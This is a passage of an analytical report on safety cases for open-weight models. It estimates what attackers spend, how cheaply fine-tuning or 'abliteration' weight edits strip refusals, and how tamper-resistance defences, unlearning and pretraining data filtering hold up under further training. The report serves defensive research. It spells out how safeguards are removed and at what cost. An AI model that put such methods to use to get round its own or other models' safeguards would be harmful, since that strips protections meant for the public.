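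Readers can't tell whether a test was realistic unless the developer states which attacker it assumed. Whether a model should get five attempts at a task or a hundred, for example, depends on how much time and money the attacker has. Two companies may also appear to measure the same risk while assuming different attackers. Zhang wants developers to fix the attacker's profile before they run the tests, as medical researchers register a trial's analysis plan in advance. Otherwise a developer could look at the results and then choose a budget at which its model passes.

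He based his financial tiers on what attackers have spent. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo about $69 million. The evidence on time is thinner. Only 272 of 1,360 terrorism cases in an American database had usable dates, and 98% of those plots lasted no more than three years.

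Past attackers' spending is a reasonable starting point, but those attackers didn't have capable AI models. A model that replaces scarce expertise could draw in people who would never have tried before, or let a small group attempt something that used to require a large one. The few expensive plots also matter disproportionately, because a group that could spend tens of millions of dollars could attempt far more than the typical plotter.

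### One skilled team can supply everyone else

In Zhang's scheme, people who change a model's weights themselves belong to the fourth of five tiers of technical sophistication. He places the graduate researcher in the second and the criminal group in the third. A developer that considered each profile separately might conclude that neither could make a dangerous derivative.

But both could download a derivative that a skilled team has published. Using it takes only the skill to run a model, or to write prompts if somebody else hosts it. Tse and colleagues, who sort attackers into their own four tiers, consider this interaction between tiers more important than any single tier.

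The developer therefore has to set separate budgets for making a derivative and for using it. The first should reflect the most capable team likely to publish its work, and the second the person who would attempt the harm. In the microbiologist's case, the developer should test how much a skilled team's derivative would help someone with graduate training and $1,000. A test in which the microbiologist has to do the fine-tuning would miss most of the danger.

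Some skilled teams will not publish the models they fine-tune. A criminal group that has paid for a specialised model may want to keep its advantage, and a state will usually keep its work secret. Hobbyists and researchers publish much more freely, often because they dislike refusals or want to study them. People tend to share models with refusals removed, so a developer should assume that anyone can get one. It can assume that fewer people will have access to a costly derivative built on private data, provided it explains why the makers would keep that model to themselves.

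### What the compute costs

A rule of thumb gives the computing cost of full fine-tuning:

C ≈ 6ND

In the approximation C ≈ 6ND, C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and another four to calculate how the weights should change. Low-rank adaptation skips part of that second calculation, so it needs roughly a third fewer operations in total.

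*Deep Ignorance* tested resistance to attacks of up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters, training on that many tokens takes

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

An H100, a common Nvidia data-centre chip, can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, so one chip would need just under nine hours for the attack. At $2.50 an hour, that costs about $22. If the work divided perfectly among 64 chips, it would take about eight minutes and cost the same, which agrees with the estimate by Casper and colleagues.

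Rental prices are now somewhat higher. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November, which makes the same attack cost about $26. The cost depends on which price an attacker would pay. In mid-October, completed rentals averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Even at that advertised rate, the attack costs $31.

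At $2.50 an hour, a $1 million budget buys about 45,000 times as much compute as the example uses, or about 39,000 times as much at $2.95. An attacker could spend most of that compute on failed experiments. Even $50,000, which is more than nearly all of the European plots cost, pays for over 1,900 attempts. Resistance to fine-tuning on 300 million tokens is therefore good evidence about an attacker with little data or skill, but almost no evidence about one with $1 million and plenty of both.

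The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on sensible budgets for small models. At $2.95 an hour, $1 million would train a model with 7 billion parameters on nearly 12 trillion tokens, which is enough to pretrain one from random weights. An attacker with that money, the data and a competent team would have little need for the released weights. Zhang places large-scale malicious fine-tuning in his band of $1 million to $10 million, citing OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, which assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget. That budget makes sense for a large model, but for a small one it comes close to assuming that the attacker can pretrain a model from scratch.

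Feng and colleagues compared harmful fine-tuning of a finished model with instruction-tuning from scratch, which means teaching a pretrained model to follow instructions without any safety training. Their harmful fine-tuning runs, on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, took 1.00 to 1.83 hours on one H200. Other developers used 500 to 2,560 chip-hours to instruction-tune models with 7 to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Feng and colleagues estimate that instruction-tuning from scratch takes roughly 270 to 1,400 times as many chip-hours, and conclude that attackers would prefer to alter a finished model.

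The preference is plausible, but instruction-tuning isn't very expensive. At November prices, the fine-tuning attacks cost between $7 and $13. The cheapest instruction-tuning run in the comparison used 500 hours on H100s, which would cost about $1,500, and another used 1,024 hours, or about $3,000. Feng and colleagues assume an attacker who can afford fine-tuning but not instruction-tuning. Based on compute alone, only people in or just above Zhang's lowest financial tier fit that description. Getting enough training examples is probably a bigger obstacle, since the instruction-tuning runs used between 940,000 and 5 million, although some collections of that size are public.

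A developer that also publishes the pretrained version of its model, from before any refusal training, should therefore include attacks that start from that version in the attack budget. Otherwise it may put a lot of effort into making refusals hard to remove from the refusal-trained version while an attacker starts from the pretrained one.

### When the model has a trillion parameters

For the largest models, fitting the model into memory is a bigger problem than paying for the arithmetic. Many of them send each token through only a small part of the network, so N in the formula counts only the parameters used per token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion per token, fine-tuning it on 300 million tokens takes about 40 chip-hours in theory, or $118 at $2.95 an hour.

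But the attacker has to fit all trillion parameters into memory. At two bytes each, they fill 25 80-gigabyte H100s before training starts. Full fine-tuning with a standard method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 200 chips. Those chips must exchange data constantly, so each runs slower than the formula assumes. Even at a tenth of the assumed speed, the training would cost only about $1,200. Low-rank adaptation avoids most of the extra memory, but the attacker still has to keep the original weights in memory.

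Finding dozens or hundreds of connected chips, and someone who can train a model across them, is therefore a bigger obstacle to a single run than money. Chips may also be scarce. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described on-demand rental capacity as sold out across all types of chip in early 2026. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from people altering the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. This is a fair description of who can make the altered models, but actors with fewer resources can use them too.

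Running the model costs more than altering it if the attacker needs it for long. Twenty-five H100s cost about $1,800 a day. Storing each parameter in half a byte, at some loss of quality, cuts the number of chips to seven and the cost to about $500 a day. Sharing the chips with other users cuts the cost much further. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that when rented chips are fully used, open-weight models cost $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens, or $12 to $35 per 100 million.

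A lone attacker whose chips sit idle most of the time pays far more per token than a busy host does. The attack budget for a very large model therefore depends on whether anyone would host the modified model for others. If a host would, the user needs almost no budget. If every reputable host refuses, a user with less than $1,000 could run the full-size model for only about half a day.

### How long a budget stays valid

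The cost of attacking a model changes after release, even though its published weights stay the same. Let H(B, t) be the worst-case capability at budget B, t years after release. The developer tests the model at t = 0, but its claim has to hold for as long as the safety case applies.

Several developments can reduce the money, time or skill an attack requires. Chips may perform more operations per dollar, and researchers may publish methods that need fewer examples or less memory. *TamperBench* names low-rank adaptation and abliteration as efficient methods that have already made tampering more accessible. New public datasets can supply material that an attacker once had to collect. Better AI assistants can make up for some of the skill an attacker lacks, and Zhang allows for planning times of less than a day partly because AI tools may shorten preparation. Other people may also publish modified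 versions of the model that an attacker can use.

Hardware prices sometimes move in the developer's favour. SemiAnalysis found that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. But such an increase adds only a few dollars to a cheap attack, and a better method or a newly published dataset could suddenly outweigh it. A developer should not count on expensive chips to protect a model that will remain available for years.

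One answer is a margin. Suppose the recovery cost at release is K₀ and falls by a factor of g each year. It then reaches the assumed budget B after

t = log(K₀/B) / log g

years. If K₀ is $1 million and B is $50,000, the margin is twentyfold. It lasts a little over four years if attack costs halve annually. If attack costs fell as fast as the price of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, which dropped more than 280-fold in under two years, the margin would last about a year. Running a model and attacking one are different jobs, so the comparison shows only how sensitive the margin is to the rate of decline. The margin may also be smaller than it looks, because the red team's estimate of K₀ is an upper bound.

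The other answer is to set a review date. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change in training data, post-training methods, architecture, tools or the form of release, and to review periodically whether cumulative progress has shifted the threshold for release. Developers make most of those changes themselves, but once weights are public, the important changes happen elsewhere. The list should therefore also include a new attack method, a relevant public dataset, a much stronger derivative and a large fall in prices. The developer should state the budget in operations, tokens, types of data and hours of expert work as well as in dollars, so that a reviewer can recalculate it at current prices.

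Since developers can't recall the weights after a review, the safety case has to rely mainly on the margin in the assumed attacker budget. The review date mainly marks when readers should stop relying on the argument, though reviewers can also warn hosts and defenders.

Released weights stay available while attack costs fall, so any finite margin eventually runs out. The developer has to state how long the margin should last and justify that period, for instance by forecasting when other available models will be equally capable and this one will no longer add much risk. If that forecast is three years and attack costs halve annually, the recovery cost at release should be at least eight times the assumed budget. If costs fall tenfold each year, it should be at least a thousand times the budget, and few red teams have the money to test that far.

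## Refusals and how well they survive fine-tuning

The recovery cost depends on what a modifier has to recover. If a model lacks dangerous knowledge, someone has to teach it. If it has the knowledge but refuses to share it, the modifier only has to stop the refusals. A model's ability and its willingness are therefore separate properties, where willingness means only how often the model complies. As a rough approximation, the help h that a model x gives is

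h(x) ≈ w(x) × c(x)

where w(x) is the share of harmful requests it answers and c(x) is how useful those answers would be to an attacker. Refusal training lowers w and leaves c almost unchanged.

An evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, found that Kimi K3's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, however, the model reached only step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, refuses far more. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% once its safeguards were bypassed.

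### Why refusals come off easily

Models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, and later refusal training changes little of it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, note that harmful fine-tuning often removes refusals without teaching the model anything new.

Refusals are easy to remove partly because of how models represent them. As a model processes a prompt, each layer passes the next a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that whether a model refuses depends largely on a single direction in that space. Someone modifying the model can edit its weights to suppress that direction, without any training. This technique is called "abliteration", and many uncensored models are named after it.

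Kuo and colleagues measured what such edits do to Llama 3.1 8B. On BeaverTails, a collection of harmful requests, the share that got a harmful answer rose from 13% to 85%. They counted a request as answered if any of 96 edited versions answered it, so a single edited copy would comply less often. One edited copy scored 67% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 68% before editing.

Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals, as several groups showed in 2023 and 2024. Qi and colleagues did this with ten examples. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used low-rank adaptation to undo the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and Zhan and colleagues removed protections from GPT-4.

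### Losing refusals by accident

Qi and colleagues also found in 2023 that ordinary, harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. A likely explanation is that a typical training set contains only requests and helpful answers. Nothing in it rewards the model for refusing, so the weights behind refusals can change while the model learns its new task.

*TamperBench* measures this effect with StrongREJECT, an automated judge that rates from 0 to 1 how useful an answer is for a harmful request. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious attacks. Both averages come from searching many training settings for the most harmful result, so a typical business would probably do less damage. But a business that tests its model only on the intended task wouldn't notice the damage.

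Accidental loss of refusals affects people who don't intend to misuse the model, like the hospital group in the earlier example. The developer can't prevent this loss, but can publish its refusal tests with the weights and tell anyone who modifies the model to run them again.

### Uncensored derivatives and the safety gap

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one that someone else has already made. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models...* They include derivatives of recent large models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The maker of one GLM-5.3 derivative claims that it refuses just 7.5% of harmful requests.

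Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for either. In early October the company took down a GLM-5.3 derivative whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. It left up others with similar descriptions and did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it treated them differently. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, told him that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". That is a fair description of the change in the model's willingness to answer, but how much the change matters depends on the model's capability, and recent models are capable of a lot. Stokel-Walker also cites Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts and, in a separate set of tests with its safety restrictions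 removed, complied with every harmful request.

Researchers call the difference between the guarded and the stripped model the safety gap:

G = h(stripped model) − h(released checkpoint)

If the checkpoint refuses almost everything and the stripped model refuses almost nothing, the gap G is roughly c, the model's full ability to help. G should therefore grow as models become more capable, even if their refusals are equally good.

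The measurements mostly fit this. Kuo and colleagues tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found that the edits raised the rate of harmful answers by 53, 43 and 72 percentage points, respectively. With an added defence called SEAM, the rises were 33, 38 and 71 points. Some of the increase with model size occurs because larger models have more layers, which gave the attacker more versions to try. In *TamperBench*, the same kind of attack produced StrongREJECT scores of 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, but a different attack produced nearly equal scores for two sizes of Qwen3, at 0.88 and 0.89.

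These scores probably understate the growth, because they measure answers to general harmful requests on a scale that stops at 1, and small models already score near 1. Larger models differ more from small ones in hard, specialised work, which these tests don't cover.

### Two families of defence

If fine-tuning removes ordinary refusals so easily, a developer might try to train refusals that are harder to remove. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how well it survives changes to the model's weights. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) surveys fifteen methods for increasing tamper resistance, twelve of them from 2025 or later.

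To succeed, an attacker needs a model that is both harmful and still competent, and each method tries to prevent one of these. Training lowers a model's loss, a number that measures its error, so the loss on harmful answers falls as the model learns to give them. Twelve of the methods are anchoring defences, which try to keep that loss high however the attacker trains. The other three are self-destruction defences, which let that loss fall but are designed to make the loss on ordinary tasks rise with it, so that the attacker ends up with a harmful model that no longer works properly.

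Zloczower and colleagues reduce the fifteen methods to four templates for the loss the developer minimises before release. All four start from L_align, the loss on refusing harmful requests plus L_c. The current weights are θ, and λ, α and β set the strength of the added terms.

| Template | Loss to minimise | What it protects | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | max L_align(θ + δ) over small changes δ, plus λL_c(θ) | Refusals at weights close to the released ones | Vaccine, VAA |
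| Information removal | L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR_purge(θ), where R_purge penalises useful structure in activations on harmful prompts | The model's activations as they are at release | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ is the result of a simulated attack and R penalises a bad outcome | The weights that the simulated attack reaches | Booster, TAR, CTRAP |
| Coupling trap | L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ), where L_couple ties harmful progress to general damage | A link between harmful and ordinary training | SEAM, SDD |

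SEAM shows how a coupling trap works. Let g_h be the gradient of the harmful loss, meaning the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest, and let g_c be the same for ordinary tasks. An attacker lowers L_h by moving the weights a small distance η against g_h. To a first approximation, this changes L_c by

ΔL_c ≈ −η (g_h · g_c)

SEAM trains the model so that the gradient for harmful answers (g_h) and the gradient for other tasks (g_c) point in opposite directions. This makes g_h · g_c negative, so each fine-tuning step toward harmful answers makes the model worse at other tasks (ΔL_c > 0).

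But the approximation holds only near the released weights. After many training steps, the weights have moved away from that point, and the gradients may no longer oppose each other. The other templates have the same limitation. Each protects only a limited region, defined by a set of activations or a short simulated attack, and nothing enforces the protection once further training moves the model outside that region.

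### What happens when the attacker keeps training

Zloczower and colleagues tested this prediction on six of the defences: Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and a method based on unlearning. They applied each defence to four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned every defended model with three passes through 9,000 harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails. They did this at three learning rates, which control the size of each training step, for a total of 72 runs, and did 12 more runs on undefended models for comparison. They saved 21 checkpoints from each run and used StrongREJECT to score each checkpoint's answers to 1,000 new harmful prompts.

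In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful after fine-tuning than at release. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, with rises ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. A rise of 0.022 would hardly help an attacker, so comparing defended models with undefended ones is more informative than counting how many got worse. The defences made almost no difference on Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, where the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one finished at 0.528. The harmfulness of Llama 2 defended with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while its accuracy on ordinary tasks improved from 0.451 to 0.537.

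The attack made three passes through 9,000 examples, which comes to 13.5 million tokens even if each example had 500 tokens. At the prices used earlier for a 7-billion-parameter model, that much computation costs little more than a dollar.

Some defences held up better. VAA kept the harmfulness of Zephyr, a model based on Mistral 7B, at or below 0.069 throughout. On Qwen3 with VAA, harmfulness rose to 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while accuracy on ordinary tasks dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, which is roughly what a self-destruction defence aims for. But the defended Zephyr started with an accuracy of 0.425, against 0.664 for the undefended version, so it would have been much worse for ordinary work. CTRAP destroyed little of Zephyr's general ability. Accuracy fell only from 0.574 to 0.501, while harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521.

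The experiment used one dataset, ran each combination once, and left out the information-removal template. It also stopped after three passes, so VAA's success on Zephyr might not survive more.

### Why the original tests looked better

Developers of these defences usually reported good results, often because they tested against one fixed attack. Qi and colleagues, as summarised by Zloczower and colleagues, re-examined two of the best-known methods, RepNoise and TAR. Changing the attack's random seed, training program, learning-rate schedule, prompt format or dataset was enough to overturn the original conclusions. A random seed only sets chance details of a run, such as the order of the data, so an attacker can get past a defence that depends on it by trying again.

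*TamperBench* allows for this by searching up to 40 training settings for each attack on each model. It keeps the most harmful result in which the model loses no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without that limit, the search can produce models that comply with every request but are too damaged to be much use. All 21 models, five of which had added defences, had a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model.

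Two defences were also tested against a weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful data, after being tuned against it. On Qwen3-8B, Booster cut the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, every version still reached at least 0.82. Such defences may therefore be worth having against accidental loss of refusals, when a few harmful examples slip into an otherwise harmless dataset, even though they don't stop someone who means to remove the refusals.

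Defences against fine-tuning can also fail against attacks that involve no fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues attacked models protected by SEAM or TAR with direct weight edits and another simple method. In most of their tests, fewer than 10% of harmful requests succeeded before the attack, and 16% to 96% succeeded afterward. TAR held up best. On BeaverTails, 26% of harmful requests succeeded after the attack on Llama 3.1 8B with TAR, compared with 73% with SEAM. But the TAR model scored only 47% on MMLU, compared with 68% for the original model. Kuo and colleagues propose adding simulated weight edits to the training. This cut the success rate of such edits from 93% to 49% on a small Gemma model, but in a separate test on Llama it helped against fine-tuning only when combined with TAR.

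In several of these results, the model that best resisted tampering had also lost much of its general ability. A less able model gives less help with any task, harmful or not, and a developer could get the same effect more simply by releasing a smaller model. A tamper-resistance result therefore means little without the model's scores on ordinary tests.

### Newer defences

Some recent methods have larger reported gains. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, a look-ahead defence that simulates much longer attacks than earlier defences did. Long simulations take a lot of compute, so PATCHER reuses each one for many updates. After fine-tuning on harmful BeaverTails examples, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters protected by PATCHER gave harmful answers to 18.2% of requests in one benchmark, compared with 56.0% with the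 next best method. Attackers can choose whichever dataset works, and with a different one the figures were 71.4% and 76.1%.

PATCHER's own theory also indicates where it should weaken. Suppose the developer simulates T_train steps and the attacker takes T_test, which is at least as many. The relative error in the signal that trains the defence is then at most about

η [M₋T_test + M₊G(T_test − T_train)]

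where η is the learning rate, M₋ and M₊ describe how sharply the two losses curve, and G is a constant that compares the sizes of their gradients. The bound grows with every step the attacker takes beyond the simulation. A developer can always simulate a longer attack, but it has to stop at some point and publish, and the attacker chooses T_test afterward.

In the same experiments, TAR did worse than a model without any special defence, with 91.2% harmful answers against 56.0%. But in tests by Kuo and colleagues, it was the best of five existing defences against fine-tuning, cutting the attacker's success rate from 76.6% to 50.4%. The models, data and settings differed, so a defence's ranking in one set of tests may not hold in another, and a safety case can't assume that a real attacker will use the conditions that favour the defence.

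Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple (2026) tried to make all further training require much more memory or computation. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, they replace parts of the network with much deeper, narrower ones that compute nearly the same function. Someone who only runs the model can discard each layer's intermediate results, but someone who trains it has to store or recompute them, and a deeper network has far more of them. In a test on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the locked version never reached the unlocked version's best result. To reach its own best result, it needed 4.8 times as many training tokens as the unlocked version needed to reach the same level. Each token also required a third more arithmetic, so fine-tuning took at least 6.4 times as much computation.

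Fine-tuning is so cheap that multiplying its cost by 6.4 adds little protection. The $26 attack from the previous section would still cost only about $166. Locking also lowered the model's MMLU score from 40.3% to 36.8%, and it makes fine-tuning as difficult for legitimate users, such as hospitals, as for criminals. An attacker can reverse the locking for roughly what the developer spent on it, and everyone else can then download the unlocked copy. Because the method targets training, it offers no obvious protection against direct edits to the model.

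*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) assumes a different kind of release, in which the developer leaves most weights open but protects a small component, for instance by encryption. This component blocks the training signal from harmful examples during fine-tuning. Across six combinations of model and dataset, the attack's success rate stayed close to its level before release. But the paper considers only attackers with about one 80-gigabyte chip and around 100 harmful examples, and excludes attempts to delete, replace or bypass the component. The result therefore depends on how well the developer can protect the component on hardware that the attacker owns. If the protection held, the release would no longer be fully open-weight, since users couldn't change every part of the model.

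### How much a refusal rate should count

Refusal rates are evidence in a checkpoint claim because they describe what people get from the official version, including through the many services that host it unmodified. They matter most for common harms that people stumble into or attempt on impulse, such as dangerous advice to someone in distress, because few of those people will look for another model. They matter least for rare catastrophic attacks, because someone prepared to spend months planning one can find an uncensored copy in an evening.

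A refusal rate should get no credit in a derivative claim. If the model's capability c(M) is at or above the threshold T, the recovery cost is just the cost of removing refusals, which is a few dollars, or nothing once someone has shared the result. The claim then fails at any realistic budget. If c(M) is below T, the claim may succeed, but only because the model and its derivatives lack the ability. The developer should therefore assume the model never refuses (w = 1) and measure c. OpenAI tested a version of gpt-oss without refusals for this reason. Filtering or unlearning knowledge is meant to lower c itself.

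A safety case could give tamper-resistant training some credit for making attacks more expensive. Zloczower and colleagues point to a check that Carlini and colleagues proposed in 2019 for other machine-learning defences, which is to double the length of the attack and see whether its success increases. A developer that wants the credit should plot harmfulness over the whole course of the attack, alongside the model's ordinary ability and the results for an undefended model under the same attack. It should repeat the test with other seeds, datasets and direct edits, and preferably let an outside team choose them. The developer can then multiply the cost of the cheapest successful attack by whatever increase these tests support. Even a hundredfold increase would bring a $26 attack to only $2,600, which a small group could easily afford.

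## Whether missing knowledge can be trained back in

A derivative claim doesn't count refusals as a safeguard, so it depends on c, the model's ability to help with harm. The two main ways to lower c for one hazardous subject without weakening the whole model are data filtering and unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose the knowledge. Anyone with the weights can still fine-tune the model on the missing subject, so the developer has to estimate in the safety case what resources that would take.

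### Never learned or only suppressed

Unlearning is applied to a model that already knows the subject. A common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that text on the subject produces activations close to a random vector, while activations on other text change little. The model then does badly on questions about the subject, but it may still have the knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing capabilities, and that a little more fine-tuning can revive them. An attacker then only has to disturb the wrapper to recover the knowledge. A filtered model has no such hidden knowledge, so the attacker has to teach it the subject.

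Unlearning has a poor record of removing knowledge permanently. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) lists studies in which supposedly forgotten knowledge came back after training on similar facts, after training on harmless data, and even after a single fine-tuning step. Quantization, which many people use just to save memory, can also restore it.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, applied RMU to a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Its score on WMDP-Cyber, a multiple-choice test of security knowledge, fell from 58.3% to 47.9%. Fine-tuning on harmless data alone then raised the score to 55.2%, recovering about 70% of the loss. Their own method deletes weights that matter more for the forgotten subject than for everything else. It lowered the score to 42.9%, and harmless fine-tuning did not raise it again, but the model's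 MMLU score also dropped from 78.8% to 66.8%. They expect the protection to weaken when the attacker has material on the forgotten subject.

Filtered models held up much better against harmless training. In *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that, like RMU, scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous text. A business that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own documents is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

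### How researchers measure recovery

To draw a recovery curve, researchers pretrain two models in the same way, except that one sees all the data and the other sees only what the filter lets through. They fine-tune the filtered model on text about the missing subject, test it at intervals and plot its capability against the number of training tokens or the compute used. A horizontal line on the same graph marks the unfiltered model's capability, and the point where the curve meets it shows how much training it takes to undo the filter's effect.

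Small models often score near chance on exam questions, so researchers commonly measure their loss on unseen text about the subject instead. If L(n) is the filtered model's loss after n tokens of fine-tuning and L_U is the unfiltered model's loss, the recovery point is

n* = min {n : L(n) ≤ L_U}

An attacker would choose the settings that work best, so researchers try several and report the fastest recovery.

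The recovery point differs from the recovery cost defined earlier, which uses the danger threshold T. An attacker can stop well before n* if the unfiltered model is far above T, but has to train past n* if it is below T. Most of the models in these experiments are too weak to be dangerous with or without a filter, so their curves are useful for comparing safeguards but do not give the recovery cost.

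### Filtering biology out of pretraining

*Deep Ignorance* describes models with 6.9 billion parameters that researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford pretrained from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Their filter searched every document for a list of hazardous-biology terms. The stricter version dropped every document containing at least two of the terms, which removed 8% to 9% of the documents. For the last stage of pretraining, a milder version added a small classifier that checked whether each flagged document was really a concern, which cut the share removed at that stage to about 5%. The filtering used less than 1% as much compute as the training.

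To test the results, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, when guessing should get 25%, so they removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side and has to assign the highest probability to the correct answer. On this version the filtered models scored no better than chance, and they showed no clear loss of general ability.

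The researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models in two passes through 24,453 documents on the subject, or about 305 million tokens. They ran this attack four times, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with low-rank adaptation. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as the best safeguards added after pretraining withstood.

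The paper concedes that this is "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. It comes to less than 0.06% of the tokens used in pretraining. Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, so even at $5 per chip-hour it would cost no more than about $170.

The cost of the data may be a bigger obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a good training set on a truly hazardous subject might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help, but says it is unclear how good the data would have to be. If that estimate is right, filtering could stop someone with $1,000 and no expertise, but would be much less certain to stop a group with $50,000 and a trained biologist, or anyone who downloads a model such a group has published.

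Filtering also seems to work only for certain kinds of content. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. The authors' explanation is that helping with advanced biology requires precise facts, which appear in only a small part of the training data, whereas being abusive or going along with a harmful request requires no special knowledge.

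They also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false documents about hazardous biology to the training data. This gave no convincing improvement and often raised the models' test scores. They suspect even false text made the models familiar enough with the topic to exploit shortcuts in the questions.

### Supplying the information in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested filtered models on 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail even with the abstract, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

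The paper points out that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is reasonable for a single fact, but less reassuring when the model can collect many documents, reconcile them and apply them to a problem the user doesn't understand. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for instance, can take in a million tokens at once, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

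Users can give a model documents without changing its weights, so even a safety claim about only the model as released has to account for this. A developer that relies on filtering training data should test the model with a search tool and a collection of relevant papers, before and after fine-tuning.

### Filtering single words

Filtering out whole documents is crude, because an article on growing vegetables may include one sentence about disease, and the filter must keep or drop the entire article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while keeping knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. A classifier marks the medical tokens. In one version, these tokens stay in the model's input, but the model is not trained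 to predict them. In the stronger version, a blank placeholder replaces them.

Filtering tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering documents did, for the same loss of medical ability. After further training to answer questions, filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters scored near chance on two medical exams and did about as well as an unfiltered model on subjects outside biology and medicine.

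Their best-known figure is a "compute slowdown" of about 7,000-fold for the largest model, which has 1.8 billion parameters. The slowdown is the compute used to pretrain a model on filtered data, divided by the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text. The 7,000-fold figure is for the stronger form of token filtering, and it means the filtered model did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30-fold at the same size, and both slowdowns grew with model size.

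This measures how much the filter removed, not how much training an attacker would need. An attacker starts with a model already trained in grammar, reasoning and biology, and only has to add medicine. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers, the advantages of filtering were much smaller. To catch up with the unfiltered model, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as a 1.8-billion-parameter model that had gone through RMU, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many.

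Token filtering made it easier to teach models which questions to refuse in this experiment, though missing knowledge could have made this harder. After the same refusal training, models that had never seen medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. Models trained with document filtering confused medical questions with other questions.

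### Pushing knowledge out during pretraining

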